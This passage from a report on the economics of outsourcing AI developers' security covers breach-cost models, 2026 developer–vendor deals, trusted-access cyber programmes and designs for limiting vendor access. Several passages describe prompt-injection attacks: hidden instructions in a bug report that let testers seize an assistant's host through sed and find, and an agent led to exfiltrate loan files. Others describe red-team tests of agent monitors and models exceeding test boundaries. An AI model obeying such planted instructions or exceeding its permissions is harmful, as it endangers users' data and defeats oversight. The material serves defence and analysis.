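These breach costs are assumptions, and stolen model weights are especially hard to value. The developer still has its copy, so it doesn't lose what it spent on training, but it may lose customers to whoever has the stolen copy. A breach at an ordinary company at least shows that the figures are plausible in size. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2021), a breach at the American retailer Target exposed the data of more than 100 million customers and cost the company $148 million. At that cost, the break-even in the first row is about 0.6 points.

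Target's case also shows why the developer needs its own staff. Its outside security provider, FireEye, had raised the alert, but Target did not act on it. Cutting the three in-house jobs would make outsourcing look cheaper, but the developer might then pay $1.2 million a year for warnings that nobody follows up.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

So far the developer has been choosing between two ways to buy the same cover. It also has to decide how much security is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a well-known way to work this out. Their model concerns a company that already has some security and is thinking about spending more to protect one set of information. It uses these quantities:

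- λ is the money the company loses if a breach happens.
- t is the probability that someone attacks.
- v is the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
- z is the additional amount it spends.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after it has spent z.

Without more spending, the expected loss is the chance of an attack (t) times the chance that it succeeds (v) times the cost of a breach (λ). If a developer faces a 20% chance of a serious attack in a year, the attack has a 10% chance of success, and a breach would cost $300 million, the chance of a breach is 2% and the expected loss is $6 million a year.

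Gordon and Loeb assume that a perfectly secure system stays secure without more spending. They also assume that for any other system, each additional dollar lowers the risk by less than the dollar before it, and no finite amount brings the risk to zero. The company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents just one dollar of expected loss.

The best amount to spend depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for S, S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how effectively spending reduces the risk. They proved that for both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the developer with an expected loss of $6 million, the ceiling is about $2.2 million.

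The origin of 1/e is easiest to see in the second family, where every dollar removes the same fraction, k, of whatever risk remains. If the original expected loss is E, spending z reduces it to E × e^(−kz). The company should spend until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of loss, which happens when z = ln(kE) / k. As a share of the original expected loss, that is ln(kE) / kE, which peaks at 1/e when kE = e. The share is smaller if security spending is less effective than that, because each dollar prevents too little loss to justify spending as much, and also if it is more effective, because a smaller amount is enough.

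Spending the ceiling of $2.2 million would cut the developer's yearly risk from 2% to about 0.74%. Another $1 million would prevent only about $0.8 million of expected loss, so the developer should stop there. In the first family with β = 1, the ceiling is lower, at 25% of the expected loss, or $1.5 million, so a developer shouldn't treat 37% as a target.

The in-house team costs $3.0 million, which is above the $2.2 million ceiling, while the vendor arrangement costs $2.1 million, just below it. However, the proof assumes no new fixed costs, and round-the-clock monitoring has large ones. Gordon and Loeb explain that a fixed cost raises the ceiling by its own amount. If any monitoring requires at least five analysts at $208,000 each, the ceiling rises by about $1.0 million to $3.2 million. But the developer at the ceiling gained only $1.6 million net of its spending. If the fixed cost were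 higher than that, the developer would be better off with no monitoring. A vendor helps such a company by letting it pay only a share of the fixed cost.

Gordon and Loeb's model also implies that the most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend money. In the second family, protecting highly vulnerable information is so expensive that the company should spend nothing on it. In one of their examples, spending makes sense only when the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Similarly, an AI developer may prevent more loss by spending a dollar on protecting the weights than on protecting research ideas, even though the ideas leak more easily.

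The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2024), where both men worked, calls the model's assumptions few, basic and realistic. They are less realistic for an AI developer. The model assumes that a company can't influence the probability of an attack, but a developer becomes a more attractive target whenever it trains a better AI model. The economic model also covers a single period, while security equipment lasts for years. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* extends it over time and finds that the classic version overstates the cost of security assets, so companies should have more of them.

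The 37% limit doesn't always hold either. A single piece of equipment that cost $5 million and removed an entire $6 million expected loss would be worth buying, although it would cost 83% of that loss. Gordon and Loeb say their result depends on companies being able to spend in small steps, but many defences against the most capable states, such as new buildings and chips, can't be bought that way.

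Gordon and Loeb also leave out catastrophic losses. Their model assumes that a company cares only about the average result, so a certain loss of $6 million counts the same as a 2% chance of losing $300 million. A young developer that would go bankrupt if it lost $300 million should spend more on defence than the model suggests. Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national or public assets, and some people would put the weights of the most capable AI models in that category.

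### Harm to people outside the company

The model includes only the company's own losses. If a thief uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals' losses are left out unless they lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales for the company. The same problem arises when a paying customer uses the public service to break into a bank, because the bank has to clean up the damage.

Suppose the breach that costs the developer $300 million also does $700 million of harm to others. The total expected loss is then $20 million a year, and the ceiling rises from $2.2 million to $7.4 million. If security works as well as in the earlier example, the best amount for everyone together is about $4.9 million, which would cut the yearly risk to 0.22%. The developer has no financial reason to spend that much, because the additional $2.7 million would prevent about $5.2 million of expected harm, of which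 only $1.5 million would be its own. A developer that correctly applies the Gordon–Loeb model to its own losses can therefore spend less than half of the best amount for everyone.

Hiring a vendor doesn't solve this problem, which can also lead the developer to choose a worse vendor. In the first row of the table, the developer comes out ahead as long as the vendor adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the risk. When the breach does $1 billion of damage in total, the $0.9 million saving is worthwhile only if the vendor adds less than 0.09 points. A vendor that adds 0.2 points would therefore leave the developer better off at everybody else's expense.

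Courts can correct some of this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) extended the Gordon–Loeb model and used legal cases to estimate the harm to outsiders and how much of it companies bear. Lawsuits will probably work less well for stolen models. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy, so a victim may never find out which model the attacker used or where it came from. Misuse of the public service leaves better evidence because the developer has the logs.

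Fines and compulsory standards are other ways to make up the difference. Insurance helps a developer survive its own losses, but a policy that covers only those losses gives the developer no more reason to consider other people's losses.

### When several companies share a defender

*Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?* argues that when one company outsources its security, other companies can benefit. But when many companies rely on one vendor, an intruder who breaks into that vendor may reach all of them at once.

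Gupta and Zhdanov (2012), in *Growth and Sustainability of Managed Security Services Networks*, assume that a vendor with more clients attracts more attacks but also gains experience, so a smaller share of them succeed. They calculate expected damage as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the number of clients. For example, if going from one client to fifty raises the chance of an attack from 20% to 60% and lowers its chance of success from 10% to 2%, each client's risk falls from 2% to 1.2%. That is a good reason to join, but a successful attack now hits fifty companies instead of one.

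Gupta and Zhdanov tested their two assumptions in a simulation with network traffic from a 1999 data-mining contest, and the results supported both. This is weak support for applying them to AI platforms, because the data is very old and the number of attack types a network of a given size would see, which they used to measure the probability of attack, is an imperfect proxy for it.

Their model also suggests a problem for any vendor that wants to specialise in AI developers. A shared defence doesn't pay for itself until it has enough members, so somebody has to fund it at the start, and a profit-seeking vendor may even serve its first clients for free. There may never be enough leading AI developers for such a vendor to break even, so it would probably have to serve other technology companies too. Cooperatives also have trouble getting started. Gupta and Zhdanov point out that American industries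 set up their ISACs only after a presidential directive in 1998.

The small number of developers helps in another respect. Companies whose security affects one another tend to spend the wrong amount on it, because each ignores the effect of its choice on the others. Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, find that a vendor serving all of them can take these effects into account, but that the companies will all choose to outsource only if there are few of them.

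Cezar, Çavuşoğlu and Raghunathan (2017), in *Sourcing Information Security Operations*, found that companies that don't affect one another should outsource only if the vendor is better at preventing breaches. When breaches can spread between companies and competitors gain or lose from them, a better vendor is neither necessary nor enough to justify outsourcing. The decision also depends on whether outsourcing ties the companies' risks more closely together, and whether a company gains or loses from a competitor's breach.

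In a simplified example, two developers each have a 2% yearly chance of a breach that would cost them $300 million. Suppose that a breach at only one of them scares customers away from AI in general and costs the other $50 million, while a breach at both costs each developer only the $300 million. If the breaches are independent, each developer expects to lose about $7.0 million a year. If they share a vendor, so that both suffer a breach or neither does, the expected loss falls to $6.0 million. Now suppose that customers instead move to the safer competitor, which gains $50 million. With independent breaches, each developer then expects to lose about $5.0 million a year, compared with $6.0 million under a shared vendor, so it should avoid sharing one.

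After the incidents of 2026, some customers might switch developers and others might delay using agents at all. In either case, the developer has no reason to consider what happens to the public if thieves get two leading models in the same week.

*Managing Security Outsourcing in the Presence of Strategic Hackers*, which adds attackers who choose their targets, finds that companies may still outsource to a vendor that puts in less effort than they would themselves, because the advantages of pooling many clients' security can outweigh the lost effort. A developer therefore can't assume that a vendor is careful just because other well-run companies have hired it.

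*Information security outsourcing with system interdependency and mandatory security requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) describes a problem that governments may face if they want higher standards. In the model, a compulsory security requirement makes the vendor work harder and take on more clients. The vendor protects more companies, but they also share more risk, and if the requirement is high, society as a whole ends up worse off. Making the vendor's work verifiable can increase the loss. Hui, Hui and Yue conclude that certifying and auditing security vendors may not be advisable.

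That is a strong conclusion to draw from theory alone, and it doesn't count against modest requirements. It also doesn't address rules that limit how many developers one vendor can serve, or that make the vendor keep its clients' systems separate. But it is a reasonable warning about the standards now being prepared for AI data centres. If a standard is too hard for most developers to meet with their own staff, they may all hire the same two or three vendors, and a state that wants to steal their models would know to target those vendors first.

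## What developers and security firms gain from working together

In the cost example, the largest saving from hiring a vendor was $0.9 million a year, which would hardly matter to a leading AI developer. Developers and vendors have bigger commercial reasons to work together. Developers want large companies to trust their models enough to buy them. Vendors want early access to those models and want to sell protection for the agents that run on them. Most of the deals they announced in 2026 are therefore for defending other companies' systems, not the developer's own.

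### What each side wants

Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses must keep records for auditors and prevent leaks of confidential data. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, these businesses' existing tools could not do this for conversations with AI models, which was delaying AI developers' sales. Anthropic now offers an interface that sends records of a customer's Claude use to the customer's own security tools. Between 19 and 21 May 2026, the security firms Wiz and Cyera and the monitoring firm Datadog released products that use it.

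Anthropic could have built security tools itself, but a compliance officer is more likely to trust an established security firm. On 3 November, CrowdStrike announced a product that puts Falcon Guardian, its agent-monitoring software, inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. CrowdStrike (2026) says that customers asked for the product, and the announcement includes praise from the security chief of the snack company Mondelez. That praise is weak evidence about buyers in general, because *CrowdStrike expands Anthropic & OpenAI ties, names Sekuro* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Mondelez among the winners of CrowdStrike's customer awards.

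Security firms also reduce a developer's workload. For Cowork, Anthropic made it possible to install CrowdStrike's software, while CrowdStrike built the connection and tested installation, protection and updates. Anthropic's engineers could spend that time on other work, including research, though the announcement doesn't estimate the hours saved. Outside defenders also help developers improve their models. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI's latest cyber model addresses security researchers' complaints that the previous one kept refusing their requests.

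Every company that adopts AI agents gives security vendors something new to monitor and charge for. CrowdStrike claimed in *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it had found more than 1,800 AI applications on its customers' systems, many of which security teams had never approved. Vendors also want to see strong models before attackers can use them. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, is confident that attackers will eventually get the latest capabilities, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models* (2026). Early access gives a vendor time to prepare its products and something to advertise to clients who can't get the models themselves.

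### The main deals and whose systems they defend

| Arrangement | Date | Whose systems it defends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | 7 April 2026 | The partners' own systems, and open-source software |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Expanded in April 2026 | Those of approved defenders |
| CrowdStrike's Project QuiltWorks | 23 April 2026 | Those of companies that buy the service |
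| Palo Alto Networks' Frontier AI Defense | Expanded on 13 May 2026 | Those of Palo Alto's customers |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Expanded on 10 August 2026 | Those of approved defenders and of partners' clients |
| CrowdStrike and OpenAI | 2 September 2026 | Those of CrowdStrike's customers, including their Codex agents |
| CrowdStrike and Anthropic | 2 September 2026 | Those of Anthropic customers who buy CrowdStrike's software |

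None of these arrangements commits a vendor to guarding OpenAI's or Anthropic's model weights. Anthropic seems to be a CrowdStrike customer, because Mitchell lists it among the customer award winners too, but it could be buying protection for staff laptops or for much more sensitive systems.

CrowdStrike (2026) describes two parts to its September deal with OpenAI. In the first, Falcon Guardian watches Codex agents, which write and run code, on the computers of companies that use them. It lists each agent, along with who deployed it and what it can reach, and lets administrators decide which actions to permit. In the second, CrowdStrike uses GPT-5.6 Cyber, an OpenAI model trained for security work, in a service that looks for ways into a client's systems and advises on what to fix first. CrowdStrike limits this to approved defensive work under expert oversight. The announcement gives no price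 and mentions no payment between the two companies.

Five hours later CrowdStrike announced its deal with Anthropic, which is mainly about how customers pay. Large customers often promise an AI developer a minimum amount of spending in advance. CrowdStrike says Anthropic's customers can use part of that commitment to buy Falcon, its main security platform, through Anthropic's Claude Marketplace. A company that has promised to spend $10 million but needs only $8 million worth of Claude could put some of the remaining $2 million towards Falcon. This option makes a large commitment to Anthropic less risky and gives CrowdStrike access to money the customer had set aside for AI. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* describes this as the more novel of the two deals. CrowdStrike later announced that OpenAI's customers could pay the same way. Neither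 announcement discloses what commission the developer takes.

CrowdStrike's Project QuiltWorks coalition includes consulting firms. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Project QuiltWorks coalition to tackle AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) lists Accenture, EY, IBM's security services arm, Kroll and OpenAI as members. The project uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CrowdStrike launched a 12-month renewable subscription at the same time. Its specialists assess the client's security, scan its code with AI, work out which flaws an attacker could reach, help to fix them and report to the board. GPT-5.6 Cyber later became part of this service.

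CRN reports that QuiltWorks could not use Claude Mythos, the model at the centre of Project Glasswing, although CrowdStrike belonged to Glasswing. CrowdStrike could use Mythos to look for flaws in its own systems, but its QuiltWorks clients had to rely on other models. CrowdStrike said those models were about as effective, though it had a commercial interest in clients believing this.

Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar service, Frontier AI Defense, which combines the firm's software and specialists with outside consultants. Five consulting firms joined at first and eight more in May, including McKinsey and Infosys. Accenture and IBM belong to both this alliance and QuiltWorks. Palo Alto uses early access to OpenAI and Anthropic models to simulate attacks before they become common. In May, it told customers that they had only three to five months to gain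 an advantage over attackers, but it has an obvious reason to set a short deadline because it sells the service.

### Trusted-access programmes

A trusted-access programme gives vetted defenders models with stronger cyber abilities or fewer restrictions than the public versions. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) started with more than 40 organisations in addition to 11 outside partners, which included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the free credits would cover up to 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security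 organisations.

Glasswing partners use the model on their own systems, but their customers can also benefit when the partners fix their products. Palo Alto found seven times its usual monthly number of vulnerabilities in its products, according to Resilient Cyber. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of critical or high severity.

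Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only a limited number of partners. That may be right, but partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer. The figures count the flaws that partners found, which remain dangerous until someone fixes them.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered less restricted versions of its other models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access:

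- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware, and is open to security teams, smaller security firms and some individual researchers.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individuals can't apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move to this level.

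A vendor's access level greatly affects what it can do with a model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges and let it try each one five times. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model succeeded in four attempts with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. A testing firm without approval would get almost no help from the model on work like this.

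As a condition of approval, Anthropic normally keeps records of how participants use the models so that it can look for misuse. Those records could include unfixed flaws in the systems of a vendor's clients. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, and it has already approved some organisations to use its newest models without data retention.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber checks users' identities and gives them different levels of access. CrowdStrike joined in April 2026, according to its *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026). OpenAI then made the scheme part of a larger programme, Daybreak. WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026) dates Daybreak to May, while TechRadar dates it to June. Daybreak also includes OpenAI's code-scanning agent Codex Security and a network of security firms.

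Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) lists 16 companies in the expanded partner programme, including Accenture, PwC, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Sophos. They can use OpenAI's cyber models to test clients' systems and help fix them, but clients never get access to the models, so they can't easily repeat the work to check it. Safeguards also vary by contract, so hiring an approved partner doesn't guarantee a particular level of logging or human oversight.

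OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels of access. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* explains that Blue, the lower level, offers general models for defensive work, while Red offers models trained for tasks such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws. According to OpenAI figures that TechRadar reported but could not verify, the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5% of a set of requests from defenders, or 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber complied with 95.0%.

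Governments use Daybreak as well. OpenAI says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month to help protect its networks. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits. The credits help defenders who could not otherwise afford the models, and get them used to OpenAI's tools before they start paying.

### Partners that also compete

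AI developers have started to sell their own security products. On 20 February 2026 Anthropic released a trial version of Claude Code Security, which reads a company's code, looks for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Investors worried that AI developers would replace security firms. Resilient Cyber reports that shares fell 8% at CrowdStrike, 9.2% at Okta and 25% at JFrog, which sells tools for managing software. The bank Berenberg thought investors had overreacted, because checking application code accounts for only about 1.2% of the security market.

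By 22 May CrowdStrike's shares had reached a record. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so the recovery doesn't prove the two industries will keep cooperating. Resilient Cyber warns that a developer could decide to sell its own monitoring tools instead of opening its systems to vendors. Customers who had built their security around one developer's interface would then find it expensive to leave. A vendor that covers several developers' models would still be useful, because a developer is unlikely to monitor its competitors' agents as well as its own.

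Developers can also buy security firms. On 9 March OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models and agents for weaknesses. The deal was still subject to the usual closing conditions. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted the tools, and that it would build them into Frontier, its platform for business agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that the price was undisclosed, but that investors had valued Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, which anyone can inspect. Even so, a company using Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's would be relying on a test owned by OpenAI.

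Security firms are buying start-ups too. In September 2025 CrowdStrike made a deal to buy Pangea, whose products block hostile prompts, according to TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike to Buy Pangea, Targets Complete AI Lifecycle Protection* (2025). On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced an agreement to buy Fiddler AI, which traces what agents did and why. The same day it agreed to buy Dreadnode, whose software tries more than 100 known types of attack on AI systems. CrowdStrike disclosed neither price, but Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M* cites a Wall Street Journal report of about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike expects to complete both purchases by 31 January 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

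These are high prices for a small market. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that spending on securing AI will rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The two start-ups together would cost more than a sixth of the 2026 total. For comparison, Gartner (2025) forecast $213 billion of spending on all information security in 2025. Nearly half of the 2026 figure for AI falls into a category Gartner labels "other", so it is unclear exactly what customers are buying. Gartner also describes the market in terms of businesses that use AI, so the forecast is little help in estimating what developers spend to protect their own weights.

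Gartner expects large security companies to buy more start-ups. Customers may like getting several products from one supplier, but this leaves fewer independent firms to check that supplier's work. If the Dreadnode purchase goes through, CrowdStrike will sell both a test that finds weaknesses in agents and a product that protects against those weaknesses. A similar conflict of interest led Schneier to recommend using separate firms to run and monitor security equipment.

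### Would a vendor report its partner's faults?

CrowdStrike relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for models, sells through both companies' marketplaces and apparently has Anthropic as a customer. If Falcon Guardian showed that Codex agents often exceeded their permissions, CrowdStrike's customers would want to know. But a public report could anger OpenAI, which supplies GPT-5.6 Cyber and decides who may use it. CrowdStrike could protect that relationship without lying, either by telling OpenAI privately and waiting or by blaming the way customers had set up their agents.

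CrowdStrike has also said that a model's builder is responsible for its safety, while CrowdStrike is responsible for governing how companies use it. This division is sensible, but it could give a security vendor an excuse to say nothing about a faulty model.

The Next Web reported that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 AI models as attackers. One model refused a task because it had no credentials, but a version of the same model tuned for cyber work carried it out. Booz Allen didn't name the models. A day after that report, CrowdStrike announced its service with GPT-5.6 Cyber and did not discuss whether that model might behave the same way. The case deserved a comment, but with so little time to respond, this could easily be an ordinary omission.

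Vendors reply that they work with several rival developers. CrowdStrike calls its system for building agents "multi-model by design". Bill Fryberger of EY, a CrowdStrike partner, told CRN that his firm can't tell a client to commit to Claude on Monday and switch to OpenAI later that week, so it prefers a platform that works with whichever model is best. If OpenAI punished CrowdStrike for an embarrassing report, CrowdStrike could use Anthropic's models instead. It would also lose customers if they learned it had hidden a danger from them.

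This is a good answer when only one developer has the problem, but it works less well when all of them do. For example, every leading developer's agents can follow malicious instructions hidden in text. A vendor that told customers to stop using agents until someone solved this would upset all its partners at once and hurt its own sales of agents and agent monitoring.

CrowdStrike has shown that it will criticise a partner in public. Zaitsev said that Mythos was "painfully slow and incredibly expensive", and that between 20% and 80% of the vulnerabilities it reported were false alarms, depending on the software around it. He also claimed that an older Claude model could do virtually everything Mythos could if it had the right software. Anthropic still agreed to the marketplace deal a few months later. However, CrowdStrike sells that kind of software, so the criticism also helped its business.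 A warning that Claude was unsafe to deploy would be a harder test of CrowdStrike's independence.

Accenture's position is even more difficult. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page says Accenture will help to provide independent evaluation of its AI, and that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also belongs to QuiltWorks, Daybreak and Palo Alto's alliance, so it earns money when companies adopt AI and need help securing it. Its size may make it less dependent on any one developer than a small evaluation firm would be. But readers of its evaluation of Anthropic would need to know how much other business the two companies do together, and whether Accenture can publish bad results without Anthropic's approval.

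A fair test for bias would compare what partners and non-partners report about the same models. Researchers could plant known weaknesses in several agents, ask both groups to examine them, and record which faults each group reports to customers and how quickly. If partners reported as much as non-partners, the charge of bias would look weak. The contracts also matter, especially whether they let the developer delay publication or withdraw access after a critical report, and so does the share of a vendor's revenue that comes through the developer's marketplace. A large customer can ask for the contract terms before it buys, but someone with no stake in either industry would have to run the comparison.

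## Dividing the work and limiting the vendor's access

The harm a careless, biased or hacked vendor can do depends largely on how it connects to its client's systems. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent on her laptop to tidy a folder of loan applications. Hidden instructions in one file lead the agent to try to send the whole folder to an outside address. Depending on its connection, the vendor may block the transfer, read about it later or never notice it.

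### Four ways to connect a vendor

Exported logs are the easiest to set up. An administrator at the bank creates a key to the AI developer's compliance interface, such as the one Anthropic offers for Claude. The vendor's software uses the key to fetch new records at intervals and searches its own copy for signs of trouble. Coverage varies by product. According to Resilient Cyber, Datadog collects Claude audit logs of administrators' actions, logins and API keys, while Cyera also covers conversations and files. For ChatGPT Enterprise, CrowdStrike lists the custom assistants that employees have built and shows who made each one, which outside systems it can reach and how widely it is shared. The same product shows whether OpenAI's Codex is allowed to change code that the company stores on GitHub.

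Copying records to the vendor doesn't delay the employee's work, but the vendor learns about the loan applications only after the agent has sent them. With a read-only key, the vendor also can't change anything. Someone who breaks into the vendor's systems gets every record stored there. Even without any conversations, a thief could use a list of agents and their permissions to choose which agent to attack.

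Software on each machine can stop the agent in time. The bank installs a program that runs with high privileges, records which files other programs open and which addresses they contact, and sends these records to the vendor, which sends back rules. When the agent tries to upload the folder, the program checks the action against the rules and can block it or cut the laptop off from the network. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian works at this point, and the company says it can detect a compromised Codex agent and respond before the attack spreads.

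A check that runs on the laptop usually takes milliseconds, while one that needs the vendor's servers takes longer. The software can't inspect the internals of an agent that runs on the AI developer's servers. The vendor's connection to the software is the most dangerous one to lose control of, because an intruder who can send out rules or updates from the vendor can act on every machine at once. A developer should be much more willing to install such software on staff laptops than on the machines that hold model weights.

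A gateway is a server between the users and the model. It inspects the employee's request before passing it on, and the model's answer, including any action for the agent to take, comes back the same way. The gateway can therefore block or rewrite the hidden instructions on their way in or the upload command on its way out. It misses anything that takes another route, such as a question an employee types into a personal account.

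It also slows every exchange. If checking a request takes 0.05 seconds and checking the answer takes 0.15 seconds (made-up but plausible figures), someone asking one question will hardly notice. An agent that calls the model 200 times to finish a job will take 40 seconds longer. If the gateway breaks down, the bank has to choose between stopping all use of the model and letting traffic through unchecked.

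An intruder who controls the gateway can read everything that passes through it, which may include API keys, and can alter the model's answers. Agents act on those answers, so a false one could make an agent delete files or send money even though the model and the laptop are both working properly.

Vendor staff who work inside the client can see whatever their accounts permit and hear whatever their colleagues tell them. The client gives them a computer, an account and usually a desk, and decides whether they may change anything. They don't slow users' requests, but they take up staff time and can't catch an upload that lasts two seconds. They are better at noticing problems that nobody thought to log. An attacker who bribes one of them gets that person's access until the client cancels it, and can still learn what the person remembers, which at an AI developer may include research ideas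 worth stealing.

All four methods also work when a vendor defends the developer itself, but the possible losses are larger. A gateway in front of a developer's whole public service carries every user's conversations, not just one bank's. The developer therefore has good reason to run that gateway itself, even if it buys the filter.

### Who should do what

The table covers a developer's own platform. A bank that only uses AI has no model weights to protect and could reasonably buy more of the other services.

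| Function | Who does it | What outsiders can access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | In-house | The design of the controls, during inspections, but not the weights | Each outsider with access gives attackers another way in |
| Identity monitoring | Outside | Exported login records, and the power to lock individual accounts | Attackers use the same tricks on many companies |
| Abuse detection | In-house | Warnings about patterns of abuse, without the conversations | The work involves users' conversations and the details of the filters |
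| Agent monitoring | Shared | Software on staff machines, but not in training clusters | The vendor knows common attacks, and the developer knows what each agent should be doing |
| Attack testing | Outside | Code, design documents and an isolated copy, until the test ends | Builders tend to overlook their own mistakes |
| Incident response | Shared | Copies of affected machines, through accounts that stay off until an emergency | Outsiders have more practice, and the developer knows what each system is for |

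Agent monitoring is hard to hand over completely, because a vendor may see that an agent opened a folder of training data but not know whether its task required that. Outsiders can still test the monitoring, and METR's *Updates* describes two such tests in 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system. Both tests found vulnerabilities that the developers' own checks had missed.

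Attack testers need a lot of access, but only briefly and not to the live service. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe how their team at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products in 2025. One was an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in code. The team received the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated copy to attack.

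The testers wrote a bug report with instructions hidden in an empty link. A person looking at the report saw blank space, but the assistant read the instructions and followed them. It could run only a short list of supposedly safe commands. Two of these, *sed* and *find*, have little-known options that run other programs, and the testers used them to take control of the computing environment that hosted the assistant. From there they could reach stored copies of code from projects that used the assistant. The source code and the diagram saved the team time but weren't essential. The testers found serious flaws without touching the live service, though two products are too few to show how common such flaws are.

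Tests of a model's hacking ability, which often run with lowered safeguards, need stricter supervision. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them with new requirements for the organisations that run them, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Government testers are another option, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the American and British testing bodies.

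### Limiting what a vendor can reach

Read-only access is the easiest protection to set up. A vendor that can only read can't lock out staff or alter a model, even if an intruder takes over its systems. The developer should enforce this through the permissions on the vendor's account. A list of approved commands is not enough, as the IBM team showed with *sed* and *find*. Read-only access doesn't keep information secret, however, since a thief could still copy anything the vendor can read.

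Removing customer content makes the vendor's copy of the data less worth stealing. To spot a stolen account, the vendor needs the time of each login, the device and the rough location, but not what the user typed. The developer can also replace each name with a fixed code. The vendor can then still see that one account logged in from two continents within an hour, but only the developer can look up whose account it is.

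Credentials should expire quickly. If someone copies a key at a random moment, it will keep working for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour key. Even organisations that take security seriously lose keys. METR, which handles developers' confidential information, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

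Short-lived keys don't help much against an intruder who stays inside the vendor's systems and requests each new key as the old one expires. The developer therefore also has to monitor activity on the vendor's account, and it can ask how the vendor monitors itself. METR (2026), for example, says that it tests and audits its security at least once a year, and that automated checks prompt staff to confirm new logins and escalate any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. Twelve hours may be reasonable for a research organisation, but it is too long for a vendor that can lock accounts or install software.

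The vendor's software can also run on the developer's own computers, so that raw telemetry stays there and the vendor receives only alerts. The vendor then learns less that it can use to protect other clients. The developer still has to check each of the vendor's updates before installing it, and during that check attackers may be using the technique that the update would detect.

Separate approval means the vendor proposes an action and someone at the developer agrees to it. This is too slow for an attack that lasts seconds, so the developer can let the vendor take small, reversible steps alone. For instance, the vendor might lock up to 20 staff accounts an hour by itself but need permission for anything larger. An intruder who took over the vendor could then lock out at most 20 people an hour instead of the whole company.

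Approval works only if the approver can see what will happen. The developers of the bug-fixing assistant told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tagged a bug report for the assistant consented to everything it did, but that user could not see the hidden instructions. A vendor's request should therefore show the exact command and the accounts it will affect, not just the vendor's description.

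### The privacy of users

People tell chatbots about illnesses, divorces and trouble at work, and few of them expect an employee of a security firm to read their conversations. Removing their names doesn't always hide who they are, because someone may mention, for example, that she is the only vet in a particular village.

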